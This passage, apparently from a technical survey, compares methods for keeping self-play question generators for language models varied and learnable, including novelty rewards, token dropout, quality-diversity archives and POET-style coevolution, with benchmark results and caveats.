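| Round 3 | 46.5% | 47.5% | 51.5% | 56.5% |
| Round 5 | 39.0% | 41.0% | 43.0% | 50.5% |

Down each column, the questions generally get harder for a solver that has stopped learning. Across each row, the solver gets better at the same questions as training continues. If the proposer had drifted into pure nonsense, the questions should still get harder, but the solver shouldn't improve on them, so this is good evidence that much of the new material was learnable. Harder questions aren't necessarily new kinds of questions, though, and with only 200 questions per set, chance could easily move a figure by three or four points.

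The proposer's choice of words also became less predictable over training. Most of the direct evidence for greater variety uses the same code embeddings as the penalty, but GPT-4o also labeled fewer questions as duplicates than it did for R-Zero. Li and colleagues acknowledge that comparing questions by code may not work for tasks that are hard to formalize. A request for a poem or for advice, for example, has no obvious function to represent it.

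### Questions that are new to the solver

An archive records what the proposer has written, which may differ from what is unfamiliar to the solver. *OCNR* ("one-class novelty rewards"; Lee, Nam and colleagues, 2026) addresses this difference by training a detector to recognize questions like those the solver has already trained on. The proposer gets a higher reward for questions the detector does not recognize.

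The detector works on the solver's own internal activity. When Li and colleagues reimplemented OCNR for *Questioning the Questions*, they described the procedure roughly as follows:

1. The proposer writes twice as many questions as usual. Some go into the solver's training set and the program withholds others.
2. The solver reads each question, and the program averages the activity of its final layer over the whole text to get one list of numbers.
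3. The detector learns a single central point that helps distinguish the training questions from the withheld ones.
4. The program turns a new question's distance from this center into a novelty score and adds it to the proposer's reward with a weight of 0.3.

Training changes the solver's internal activity, so the same question can produce different activity in round five than in round one. Measuring novelty from this activity fits Hughes and colleagues' definition better than using a fixed embedding, because their definition ties novelty to a particular observer. It also requires no separate coding model.

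But being close to the center only shows that a question resembles the training material. The solver may have trained on similar questions without learning to answer them, and it may already be able to answer questions far from the center because of its pretraining. The difficulty reward has to make up for both errors.

A single center is also a crude summary of everything the solver has seen. If the solver had trained on algebra and geometry, and its activity on the two was far apart, the center could lie between them. A third kind of question near the center might then count as familiar even though the solver had never trained on it. Novelty search avoids this by measuring distances to individual neighbors.

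Lee and colleagues report that their method prevents the usual decline on mathematics and coding benchmarks and lets models improve over many more rounds. In a later rerun on a shared setup, OCNR and R-Diverse both beat R-Zero's best mathematics score, but by less than a point.

### Randomly blocking words

*Vocabulary dropout*, which Dineen and colleagues introduced in April 2026, bans a random set of *tokens* from each batch of questions and keeps no record of earlier questions. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a language model writes in. Before each batch, the program picks a new set and gives those tokens a probability of zero, so the proposer can't use them anywhere in that batch. Only the tokens needed for formatting are exempt. The program does this both while the proposer trains and while it writes questions for the solver.

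The method makes it harder for the proposer to rely on a fixed template. If a template needs ten particular tokens and the program keeps each token with 75% probability, all ten are available in only about 6% of batches (0.75¹⁰). At 85%, all ten are available in about 20% of batches. In the remaining batches, the proposer has to word the question differently or write something else.

The results suggest that dropout did somewhat more than swap in synonyms. With 25% of tokens blocked, the Vendi score was about 15 higher than in the ordinary loop, and the questions contained about 35% more learnable structure, as measured by epiplexity. They were also longer and contained more distinct numbers.

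The change can be modest, as one sample question shows. The dropout run's counterpart to the question about Sarah's five trays of cookies has Sarah baking 120 items for a school bake sale. Half are sugar cookies, four fifths of the rest are oat cakes, and the solver has to find how many granola bars remain. This question takes more steps but is still far from a competition problem.

Dineen and colleagues tried a simpler way to vary the wording, which was to raise the sampling temperature, but at 1.5 or more the proposer could no longer produce enough valid questions to fill a batch.

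After five rounds, the 8-billion-parameter solver averaged 43.8 on six mathematics benchmarks when 25% of tokens were blocked, compared with 39.4 under the ordinary loop. The untrained model scored 38.9, so the ordinary loop had improved it by only 0.5 points. Blocking tokens helped most on AMC, a set of 40 competition problems, where it added 10.9 points, though the ordinary loop's three runs varied widely on that set.

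Greater variety may not explain all of this gain. Dineen and colleagues also tested two methods that slow the proposer's loss of entropy by limiting certain updates. Each produced about half of dropout's gain, raising the average to 41.6 and 41.5, though the length and structure of the questions barely changed.

The 8-billion-parameter solver also improved on three of four tests outside mathematics, gaining 10.1 points on a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. On WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning about pronouns, it scored 4.5 points lower than the solver from the ordinary loop and slightly lower than the untrained model.

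### Training a fresh model on the verified questions

Inside the loop, a solver could improve because the questions are better or because dropout affects training in some other way. To separate the two, Dineen and colleagues took the round-five questions from four runs with the 8-billion-parameter model. They had GPT-5 mini solve each question and kept only those where its answer matched the one in the training set, which left about 20–31% of each set. Then they trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter base model on each filtered set.

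| Source of the verified questions | Average score of the fresh model |
|---|---|
| No training | 30.1 |
| Ordinary loop | 38.2 |
| Entropy control, version 1 (KL-Cov) | 39.4 |
| Entropy control, version 2 (Clip-Cov) | 37.5 |
| Vocabulary dropout | 41.3 |

The model trained on the dropout questions performed best, 3.1 points ahead of the one trained on questions from the ordinary loop. This supports the claim that the dropout questions were better, since every model started from the same weights and trained on checked answers. But most of the lead comes from two of the seven benchmarks, and one of these is AMC, where the 10-point difference is only four problems. Dropout also produced more usable questions, so if the verified sets differed in size, some of the lead could come from having more questions to train on.

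### When more variety hurt the solver

With the 4-billion-parameter model, the same 25% mask made the questions more varied but lowered the solver's average from 38.3 to 36.5, while a 15% mask raised it to 39.3. All the counts in the table come from the final round, and GPT-4.1 mini judged whether the proposer's answers were correct.

| | 4B, ordinary loop | 4B, 25% blocked | 8B, ordinary loop | 8B, 25% blocked |
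|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions within the difficulty window | 946 | 1,222 | 510 | 1,408 |
| Of these, questions with a correct answer | 275 | 269 | 163 | 325 |
| Change in Vendi score among correct questions | | +7.1 | | +2.8 |
| Solver's average score | 38.3 | 36.5 | 39.4 | 43.8 |

Variety among the correct questions rose more with the smaller model, whose solver got worse, than with the larger one, whose solver improved. The number of correct questions fits the solver results better, since it doubled with the larger model and stayed about the same with the smaller one. Two model sizes are too few to establish the cause, but the comparison is evidence against using the Vendi score to measure how useful the questions are.

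Dineen and colleagues attribute the difference to capacity. They suggest that a larger model has more ways to express an idea and can work around the blocked tokens, while a smaller one loses coherence. Masking also led to more wrong answers at both model sizes. By the last round, the share of all the proposer's questions with correct answers was about six percentage points lower with the mask than without it, and the solver trains on those answers.

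Dropout also hurt when an 8-billion-parameter proposer was paired with a 4-billion-parameter solver, lowering the solver's average by 1.4 points. Dineen and colleagues argue that the proposer was already poorly matched to the solver's abilities and that dropout made the mismatch worse. They point out that questions from the larger proposer had trained a small model well in the experiment with fresh models. But that experiment used only verified answers, so wrong answers in the live loop could also explain the difference.

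Pressure for novelty can be too strong even when a model judges the type of question directly. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li and colleagues tested a reward that compares each new question with others chosen at random from its batch. If the judge finds any of the same type, the new question gets no reward for difficulty. A question whose type makes up 20% of the batch passes about 17% of the time with eight comparisons and about 3% of the time with sixteen.

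The stricter version produced a broader prompt set. In round four, the five largest types made up 16.8% of the solver's training questions, compared with 30.0% under the looser version. But the solver's mathematics scores were lower in every round. Li and colleagues suggest that the stricter check also removed harder versions of familiar questions that the solver could still have learned from.

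## Keeping an archive with a place for each kind of task

A reward for novelty scores every familiar kind of question lower, even if the latest example is better than the earlier ones. *Quality-diversity search* avoids this by comparing each question only with others of its own kind. A good algebra question can then replace a worse one without pushing out a question about geometry.

### How MAP-Elites works

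Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe a simple method of this type called MAP-Elites. Suppose an engineer wants fast robots in a range of sizes. The method has six steps:

1. Choose a measure of performance, here speed, and the *descriptors*, which are the features that should vary. Here they are height and weight.
2. Divide each descriptor into ranges. Ten ranges of height and ten of weight make an archive of 100 cells, each with room for one robot.
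3. Generate some random designs and put each in the cell that matches its height and weight. If several belong in the same cell, keep the fastest.
4. Pick a filled cell at random and make a slightly changed copy of its robot.
5. Test the copy to find its speed, height and weight. It may belong in a different cell from its parent.
6. Store the copy if its cell is empty or if it is faster than the robot already there. Otherwise, discard it.

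The program repeats the last three steps until time runs out. For training prompts, the descriptors might be a question's topic and the number of steps in its solution, and performance might be how evenly the question splits the solver's answers.

Novelty search does not reward a faster robot of a familiar size, whereas MAP-Elites keeps the fastest robot it has found at each size, even if that robot is slow. Novelty search can also return to areas it has left. Mouret and Clune note that its archive limits this cycling but does not eliminate it. In MAP-Elites, a filled cell stays filled, so rediscovering a stored solution adds nothing to the archive.

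Mouret and Clune tested the method on simulated soft robots, using the share of stiff material and body size as descriptors. MAP-Elites filled many more cells than an algorithm that rewarded only performance and another that also rewarded diversity. But in the cells they filled, the other algorithms came closer to the best known robot, probably because MAP-Elites divided the same number of trials among far more cells. These results are preliminary because each method had only five to eight finished runs.

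### Archive coverage and QD-score

*Archive coverage* is the number of filled cells divided by the number that could be filled. The second number is usually unknown, so Mouret and Clune estimate it by counting every cell that any run of any method filled. A cell that every method missed therefore doesn't lower any method's coverage.

The *QD-score* adds up the best performance in each cell, counting an empty cell as zero. If an archive has items that score 90, 80, 70 and 60 in four of its five cells, its coverage is 80% and its QD-score is 300. Another archive that fills all five cells with items that each score 20 has 100% coverage but a QD-score of 100.

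In *Quality Diversity*, Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016) found a similar gap when they used MAP-Elites to train simulated robots to drive through a maze. The archive had 1,024 cells and a maximum QD-score of 1,024,000. In three of the 20 runs, the program filled every cell but scored only 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000, because many cells contained robots that never got out of the first dead end. The QD-score can also hide empty cells, since two excellent items can add up to the same total as four mediocre ones. It is therefore best to report both the QD-score and the number of filled cells.

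### An archive that changes with the solver

A problem in the archive gets easier as the solver improves, whereas a stored robot's speed stays the same. *DéjàQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) adapts MAP-Elites to allow for this. It scores each problem by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the solver's chance of success. Stored scores shrink over time, and the program measures a problem's score again whenever the solver trains on it.

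DéjàQ starts with grade-school word problems and gives each type of setting, such as professional or recreational, its own cell in the archive. The model being trained rewrites a stored problem to fit a setting with a low score. In one example, it takes a problem about how long a fog bank takes to cover a city and moves the fog to a scientific experiment, but keeps the same numbers and answer.

Röpke and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way. Its accuracy on somewhat harder versions of the starting problems rose from 77.4% to 84.1%, while training on the original templates lowered it to 63.4%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model scored 68.0% before training and 67.4% after. A second version that could also add irrelevant details and change the mathematics scored 69.6%. The margins of error are about four points either way, so these scores are hard to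 tell apart. The results fit the choice of descriptor, since the archive can cover every setting without any new mathematics. Röpke and colleagues didn't test the same rewriting without the archive, so the gains on word problems may come from the rewriting alone.

Errors in the score also do more harm when each cell holds only one problem, because an invalid problem with a high score can keep a valid one out. When the researchers simulated the archive with trained models, about 36% of the generated problems were invalid, and those with high scores were more likely to be invalid.

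### Prism's reward for neglected clusters

*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) applies the idea of separate cells to R-Zero's loop. Before self-play starts, its method, Prism, embeds the problems in the training set of MATH, a collection of human-written competition problems, and divides them into 128 clusters. The clusters never change, and each new question counts toward the one with the nearest center.

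The proposer's reward is:

reward = difficulty score × (1 + 5 · exp(−*n* ÷ mean *n*))

Here *n* is the visit count of the question's cluster, and the mean is over all 128 clusters. After each batch, the program multiplies every cluster's count by 0.99 and adds 0.01 for each new question in that cluster. The counts carry over between rounds, so a cluster that was crowded in an earlier round still gets a smaller bonus.

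The difficulty score is 1 − |*s* − 0.75| ÷ 0.4 when the solver's self-consistency *s* is between 0.5 and 0.9, and zero otherwise. It peaks at 1 when three quarters of the answers agree, whereas R-Zero's difficulty reward peaks when half agree.

A question of this ideal difficulty has a reward of 1 + 5 · exp(−0.1), or about 5.5, if its cluster's count is a tenth of the mean. If the count is three times the mean, the reward is 1 + 5 · exp(−3), or about 1.25.

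| Self-consistency | Count a tenth of the mean | Count equal to the mean | Count three times the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 2.07 | 1.06 | 0.47 |
| 0.75 | 5.52 | 2.84 | 1.25 |
| 0.90 | 3.45 | 1.77 | 0.78 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An unsolvable question gets a difficulty score of zero if fewer than half of the solver's answers agree. Its reward is then zero in both the neglected cluster (0 × 5.52) and the crowded one (0 × 1.25). If the bonus were added to the difficulty score instead, the proposer could earn it with an unsolvable question. However, a flawed question can still get the full reward if three quarters of the answers agree on the same mistake.

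In practice, the bonuses probably differed less than in this example. In the settings Mishra lists, every count starts at 1 and the proposer trains for only 24 steps over four rounds. With one update per step, a cluster that never received a question would still end with a count of 0.79. For that to be a tenth of the mean count, each batch would have to contain more than 4,000 questions.

Like MAP-Elites, Prism divides the task space into cells, but it keeps only counts, while MAP-Elites keeps the best question in each cell. If the proposer stopped writing geometry questions, MAP-Elites could make a new one by varying a stored one, but Prism couldn't reward one until the proposer happened to write it.

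### Prism's results

Mishra compared Prism with R-Zero, Absolute Zero, SPICE and two versions of R-Few, which shows the proposer a few human-written examples. All started from Qwen3-4B-Base. Mishra reran R-Zero under the same conditions as Prism and took the other scores from published work.

| Benchmark | Before training | R-Zero | Best of the other baselines | Prism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 72.6 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 93.5 |
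| MATH-500 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 78.0 | 81.0 |
| AMC | 47.5 | 57.3 | 57.5 | 61.3 |
| Minerva Math | 42.3 | 52.9 | 53.2 | 56.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 34.8 | 44.6 | 42.8 | 45.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 13.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 19.1 | 12.9 |

Prism had the highest score on every benchmark except AIME 2025, where SPICE was well ahead. Some of Prism's leads are small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so its 3.4-point lead over R-Zero there is about one problem. Mishra doesn't report how much the scores vary between repeated training runs.

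Prism also starts each round's proposer from a copy of the latest solver, while R-Zero continues training the previous proposer. Mishra tested the two changes separately and together on MATH-500. The cluster reward alone raised R-Zero's score from 79.6 to 80.5, the new starting point alone lowered it to 79.1, and the two together raised it to 81.0. These tests don't separate the effect of the cluster bonus from that of the change in target difficulty, which could also have affected the score.

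The benefit also depended on the weight of the bonus. Prism scored 78.3 with a weight of 1, 79.8 with 3, 81.0 with 5 and 78.8 with 8, so two of the four settings did worse than R-Zero. Mishra attributes the drop at 8 to the proposer favoring obscure clusters over quality. But a weight of 1 also did slightly worse than no bonus, which suggests that chance differences between runs may be as large as the effect.

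Prism had a much clearer effect on coverage:

| Proposer | Clusters with at least one question | Share of questions in the ten largest clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 89 of 128 | 61.2% |
| R-Zero | 65 of 128 | 79.5% |
| Prism | 107 of 128 | 42.4% |

More than a third of R-Zero's questions fell into one cluster. Almost all of these asked for the smallest number that makes one polynomial divisible by another, or something very similar. This supports the earlier findings about R-Zero's narrowing. The evidence for Prism's breadth is weaker because Mishra measured it with the same clusters the reward used.

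The clusters also don't show whether questions repeat. Mishra prints five questions to illustrate Prism's variety, and one is the question about arranging the letters of MATHEMATICS that Li and colleagues found repeated in several rounds of R-Zero. Prism doesn't store questions, so it can't distinguish a new question in a neglected cluster from a copy of an old one.

### Sorting problems by skill

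*SPARQ* (Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem by the skills its solution requires, such as algebra combined with the pigeonhole principle. A language model labels each problem with up to three skills from a list of the 100 most common in the MATH training set.

SPARQ starts with the 7,500 problems in that set, and a 27-billion-parameter model writes variations on them. A 9-billion-parameter student then attempts each new problem 16 times. A problem's quality is one minus the student's success rate, or zero if the rate is below 0.1 or above 0.9. If the student succeeds on four of the 16 attempts, the quality is 0.75.

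The researchers tried four ways of choosing which problem to vary next. The program drew from either the original problems alone or the original problems plus the best new ones, and it chose evenly among either problems or skill combinations. The version that includes new problems and chooses evenly among skill combinations is closest to MAP-Elites, although the cell for each combination can hold several problems rather than one.

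This version produced the most variety. After 100,000 problems, the usable ones covered about 3,000 skill combinations, compared with 2,000 for the simplest version, which chose evenly among the original problems. But the simplest version trained the better student, raising its accuracy on the MATH test from 38% to 47%, compared with 44% for the version closest to MAP-Elites. The student trained with the simplest version also did best on AIME, a harder competition that wasn't the source of the starting problems.

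In a second experiment, Havrilla and colleagues compared ways of selecting equally sized training sets from 300,000 problems produced by the simplest version. Selecting for both quality and variety worked best at nearly every size. With about 32,000 examples, the student reached 45.5% on the MATH test. Selecting for quality alone helped more on that test than selecting for variety alone, while variety helped more on AIME.

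The two experiments compared different things, so their results need not conflict. In the first, each method generated the same number of problems. The simplest method produced usable problems more reliably and never made new problems from its own invalid ones. The versions that reused their highest-quality problems often did, because harder problems were more likely to be invalid. This is evidence that an evolving archive can be a poor way to produce variety. The second experiment controlled for the number of training examples, so it is better evidence on whether variety helps.

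With 96 attempts per AIME problem, the student trained on the most varied set solved 25% of the problems at least once, compared with 19% for a student trained on a random set, but it had no clear advantage with fewer than 16 attempts. SPARQ trains the student only once, after all the problems are ready, so these results don't show how the archive would affect a loop that runs for many rounds.

### Who chooses the descriptors

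In each of these systems, people chose the descriptors or the material from which the descriptors were drawn. Röpke and colleagues read the starting problems and wrote the list of settings themselves. In Prism and SPARQ, the clusters and skills come from MATH, so they reflect what the people who wrote its competition problems considered worth asking.

A poor choice of descriptors can remove the benefit of the archive. *Discovering Quality-Diversity Algorithms via Meta-Black-Box Optimization* (2025) tested a quality-diversity method on robot control with random numbers as descriptors. The method did about as well as an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, and much worse than it did with meaningful descriptors.

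Even a meaningful descriptor may guide the search poorly. Pugh and colleagues wanted robots that drove through mazes in many different directions. In the hardest maze, searching for new finishing positions gave a higher QD-score for directions than searching for new directions. A robot can try every sequence of directions without reaching the goal, but searching for new positions eventually brings it there. Using both descriptors worked well in all three mazes. A proposer might likewise need one descriptor for the range of topics and another to lead it toward more useful problems.

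An archive also needs a way to assign each item to a cell, and the proposer can exploit weaknesses in that method. In *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models*, Pourcel, Colas and colleagues (2023) asked a language model for puzzles that needed particular combinations of programming skills. In early tests, it wrote simple, generic puzzles and listed the requested skills in their descriptions. A labeling model then put these puzzles in rare cells, and the program reused them as examples, which spread the false labels. The researchers reduced the problem by having a model write each description without seeing the requested skills.

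### Tasks outside the map and empty cells

A fixed map has no cell for an unexpected kind of task. Prism assigns every question to the nearest of its 128 clusters, however far away that is. If the proposer began writing logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, Prism might count them as combinatorics. Their reward would then depend on how neglected that cluster was, and they would earn nothing extra for being a new kind of question. Mouret and Clune acknowledge that MAP-Elites has the same limit and isn't truly open-ended, because it can't add types of cells that weren't in the original map.

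A cell may be empty because nothing suitable can fill it. For example, some combinations of height and weight may be impossible for a robot. Similarly, SPARQ's list of 100 skills gives 166,750 combinations of up to three skills, but many of them may not make sensible problems. Coverage of 3% could therefore be close to the practical maximum or far below it.

Every cluster in Prism contains human-written problems, so it must be possible to fill the 21 clusters that have no generated questions. But some of them may contain only problems that the solver always gets right, and Prism gives no reward for writing more of those. Leaving such a cluster empty could be sensible during training, although it would still lower the coverage figure. Harder problems written to fill it might also end up in a different cluster, since difficult problems often involve different ideas.

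### Learned descriptors

Another option is to have a program find the descriptors. *Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors* (2019) does this for robots by compressing data about their behavior into a few numbers. *AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) derives descriptors from how often a controller brings a robot into each possible state. These methods can pick up differences that nobody thought to list. But people still choose the data and the compression method, and a large difference in the data may not matter for the task.

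For text, *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026) combines a learned compression of an embedding to two numbers with hand-chosen features, such as a program's length and complexity. It fits the compression to 1,000 reference samples and then keeps it fixed, so an item's place doesn't change between runs. As with Prism's clusters, the disadvantage is that the reference samples determine which differences the map can represent well.

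*Skill Self-Play* (2026) uses a library of skills that changes during training. The proposer receives a skill from the library and writes a task for it, using a program supplied with the skill to check the result. Changing the library could make room for kinds of task that weren't in the original, but the number of skills covered would no longer be comparable between rounds because the list would have changed. Tracking whether coverage narrows would require a second map that stays fixed.

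## Evolving tasks and solvers together

Another line of research evolves the tasks and the solvers at the same time, whereas MAP-Elites and Prism sort tasks into a fixed map. New tasks are variations on earlier ones, and which variations stay depends partly on the solvers' results. Researchers developed this approach with simulated robots and have since adapted it to language models.

### How POET works

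In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) trained simulated two-legged robots to walk across obstacle courses. A few numbers describe each course, such as stump height, gap width and ground roughness. A small neural network, called the agent, controls the robot. The agent gains points for moving forward and loses 100 if the robot falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with a score of at least 230.

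In the main experiments, POET kept up to 20 active courses, each paired with its own agent. It starts with flat ground and an untrained agent, then repeats these steps:

1. Every so often, copy some courses whose agents score at least 200, and randomly change the copies, for example by widening the gaps.
2. Try a copy of the parent course's agent on each new course. Discard the course if the score is below 50 or above 300. This test is the *minimal criterion*, and it removes courses that are too hard or too easy.
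3. Among the remaining courses, give priority to those least like earlier ones. When the population is full, remove the oldest.
4. Train every agent on its own course.
5. From time to time, try each agent on the other courses. If it does better than a course's current agent, immediately or after one training step, replace that agent with a copy of it. This step is called *transfer*.

An earlier method that inspired POET kept a maze only if an agent could already solve it. POET also keeps a course that no agent can solve yet if an agent gets far enough to suggest it could learn.

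POET's minimal criterion resembles R-Zero's difficulty window, since a task either passes or fails. But R-Zero also rewards its proposer more for questions near the middle of that window. If novelty alone decides which passing courses enter POET's population, a course gains nothing from being closer to an ideal difficulty. However, Wang and colleagues write that they admitted the lowest-scoring courses when too many passed, so difficulty may have had some influence on selection in their experiments.

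### Courses that direct training couldn't solve

To test whether POET's courses were difficult, the researchers trained new agents from scratch on three courses that POET had created and solved. They used POET's training algorithm and made five attempts per course. The best scores were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps, all far below 230. The agents had learned to walk up to a difficult obstacle and stop, which avoided the penalty for falling.

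Wang and colleagues also tried a conventional curriculum that began with flat ground and gradually increased the obstacles until they matched a chosen course. Agents trained this way often solved courses in the easiest of three difficulty classes but failed on the harder ones.

Both comparisons favor POET because the researchers chose courses it had already solved. They acknowledge that POET can't guarantee a solution to a course specified in advance. The curriculum also received only as many training steps as POET had spent on the target's line of ancestors, but POET had trained many other agents too and couldn't have known beforehand which would be useful.

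Transfer explains much of POET's success. In one run, an agent learned to cross flat ground in a crouch. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. A copy of the improved agent then replaced the crouching one on the flat course. After the same amount of training, the upright agent scored 349 there, compared with 309 for the crouching one.

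In three further runs with transfer turned off, POET solved no courses in the hardest class, and the courses it did solve covered less of the task space. These runs still trained many pairs of courses and agents side by side, so that alone wasn't enough.

### Measuring novelty by how agents rank

The original POET measured a course's novelty from the numbers that describe it. Someone had to choose those numbers, and two courses with different numbers might require the same way of walking. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) instead compared courses by how the agents rank on each one.

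The program tests every current and archived agent on each course. It clips very low and very high scores so that differences between two complete failures or two easy successes don't count, then ranks the agents from worst to best. It rescales the ranks to run from −0.5 to 0.5 and measures the distance between the courses' lists of ranks. The table shows invented ranks for three agents.

| Course | Agent that shuffles | Agent that jumps | Agent that lifts its legs high |
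|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Gentle slope | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| High stumps | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The distance between flat ground and the gentle slope is 0, even though they look different. The distance between flat ground and high stumps is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41. A course's novelty is its average distance from its five nearest neighbors, as in novelty search.

This method produced the same variety as the hand-designed measure on the original type of course, but needed 82% more computation. However, it also works on terrain with no ready list of features, such as the irregular landscapes that Enhanced POET generates with a small neural network. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) adapts the idea into a general measure of diversity between opponents.

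Applied to training prompts, the method would treat two questions as different if they produced different rankings of a group of solvers. One solver might do better on an algebra question and another on a geometry question, so the method could distinguish the questions without subject labels. But a loop with a single solver has nothing to rank. It could rank saved versions of the solver from earlier rounds, but if each version were better than the last on every question, the rankings would all be the same.

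Wang and colleagues also introduced a measure of progress, which counts the new courses that pass the minimal criterion against every agent so far and that some agent eventually solves. The original POET stopped making progress after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET kept making progress for all 60,000 iterations, though somewhat more slowly in the second half. The researchers attribute the original's plateau to its small set of obstacle types. Enhanced POET differs from the original in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate that cause. But the plateau means that a system with a population, novelty pressure and transfer can still run out of new tasks.

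### Regret and impossible tasks

POET relies on thresholds to remove impossible courses, and people have to set those thresholds. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, built the check into the reward. Their method, PAIRED, trains three models. An adversary designs mazes, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, try to solve them. The adversary's reward is the *regret*:

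regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score

The protagonist learns to reduce this gap, while the adversary and the antagonist learn to widen it. The table uses invented scores to compare regret with a simpler reward that gives the adversary the negative of the protagonist's score.

| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Reward for making the protagonist fail | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No route to the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
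| Difficult but possible | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |

The impossible maze is best for the adversary under the simpler reward but earns it nothing under regret, because the antagonist can't solve the maze either. If agents also score more for finishing quickly, regret is highest for the easiest maze that the protagonist fails and the antagonist solves. As the protagonist learns to solve such mazes, the adversary has to find harder ones.

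In practice, PAIRED compares the antagonist's best score over several attempts with the protagonist's average. Dennis and colleagues found that this made the reward less noisy, but it also means that two equally good agents can produce regret. If each solves a maze on half of its attempts, the antagonist's best score will usually be 1 and the protagonist's average about 0.5. PAIRED can therefore reward a maze just because its outcome is uncertain, much as R-Zero rewards a question that splits the solver's answers.

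The researchers then tested protagonists on mazes that people had designed. On one called Labyrinth, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained under the simpler reward and 0% for agents trained on random mazes. On another, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the other two groups in 0%.

Dennis and colleagues also ran the simpler reward with populations of adversaries and agents. During training, these agents learned to solve mazes no more complex than agents trained on random mazes could. They call this their closest approximation of POET, but their description includes neither POET's minimal criterion nor its novelty ranking. The result is therefore better evidence that a population doesn't make up for a reward that favors impossible tasks than it is evidence about POET.

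Regret doesn't reward variety among tasks, so an adversary could keep building one kind of maze as long as the antagonist kept outscoring the protagonist on it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) observes that regret serves the same purpose as the learnability signals used to generate tasks for language models. Regret's protection against unsolvable tasks also depends on reliable scores. A simulator can determine whether an agent reached the goal, but if a majority vote supplied the answer key, two language models could score differently on a question with no correct answer.

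### Environments written as code

POET and PAIRED can only rearrange the parts their designers supplied, such as stumps or walls. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removed much of this restriction by having a language model write each task as a Python program that defines the simulated world, the reward and the conditions for ending an attempt.

OMNI-EPIC keeps an archive of tasks that its agents have solved or failed. A language model reads several similar tasks from the archive and describes a new one that should be learnable and interesting. It then writes the code for the task and has up to five chances to correct errors. In a separate request, a language model compares the task with its nearest neighbors in the archive and rejects it if it isn't interestingly new. If the task passes, a simulated robot trains on it, starting from what an earlier agent learned on the most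 similar solved task.

In one run, once agents had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, OMNI-EPIC combined the two. After an agent failed to push a box across a moving platform, later platform tasks had no box.

Faldor and colleagues tested the archive and the request for interesting tasks by removing each in turn. In long runs that skipped training and assumed agents would solve every task, the full system covered more of a grid of task embeddings than either reduced version, though each version ran only three times. In shorter runs with training, the full system also produced more tasks that were solvable and interesting. But a language model judged which of these tasks were interesting, which favors the system designed to satisfy such a judge.

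### Whose idea of interesting

Faldor and colleagues argue that earlier attempts to define interestingness with a formula led to pathological results, and that a language model has learned from internet text what people find interesting. Its judgments come from people who write online, and the researchers' prompts and the model's later training probably shape them further.

Such a judge could reject useful practice because it is dull. The researchers give kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different positions as an example of tasks that are learnable but not meaningful, but a robot that had to play football would need that practice. A language model also proposes the tasks, so a kind of task that people rarely write about may never reach the judge.

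The researchers' study with 50 people examined whether agents had completed their tasks, so it doesn't settle how well the model's taste matches human taste. People agreed with the automatic success check 72.7% of the time, which means many unsolved tasks could enter the archive as solved.

Enhanced POET measures a task's novelty by how the current agents rank on it, while OMNI-EPIC uses a language model to judge novelty from text. Ranking can detect a difference that nobody has described, but only if it affects the current agents. A language model can identify a promising task before any agent has tried it, but the tasks it selects may have little to do with what the agents need to learn.

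### Keeping old tasks in play

*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write both the tasks and the programs that solve them. It adds both to growing collections and tests every solver on every task. It then finds the mixture of solvers with the best worst-case result, and the language model writes a new task to exploit that mixture's weaknesses.

Suppose an older solver succeeds in 90% of attempts on maze 1 and 20% on maze 2, while a newer one succeeds in 30% and 80%. Keeping only the newer solver would mean succeeding only 30% of the time on maze 1. Using the older solver 42% of the time and the newer one otherwise gives about 55% on both mazes. Sygkounas and colleagues report that mixing solvers this way was essential to avoid forgetting earlier tasks.

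This could help limit the return of old templates that Li and colleagues found in R-Zero. But COvolve creates each new task by changing the latest one, so all its tasks belong to one line of descent. POET can branch from any course whose agent does well enough, which gives it more chances to develop different kinds of task.

### Evolving language models with their tasks

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) applied coevolution to whole language models. Its system, AC/DC, starts with at least three models fine-tuned from the same base, such as one for mathematics, one for code and one for general use. It creates new models by *merging* two parent models. It calculates how each parent's weights differ from the base, adds a weighted combination of these differences to the base, and makes small random changes to the result.

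A separate language model, called the scientist, writes the tasks. Each consists of a question, an answer and a Python function for scoring responses. The scientist starts from an existing task and makes it harder or easier, or writes a new variant, depending on how many models can solve it. A judge compares the new task with the three closest earlier tasks, and the scientist then checks the new task by trying to solve it. If none of the evolving models can solve a task, the program restores its parent task.

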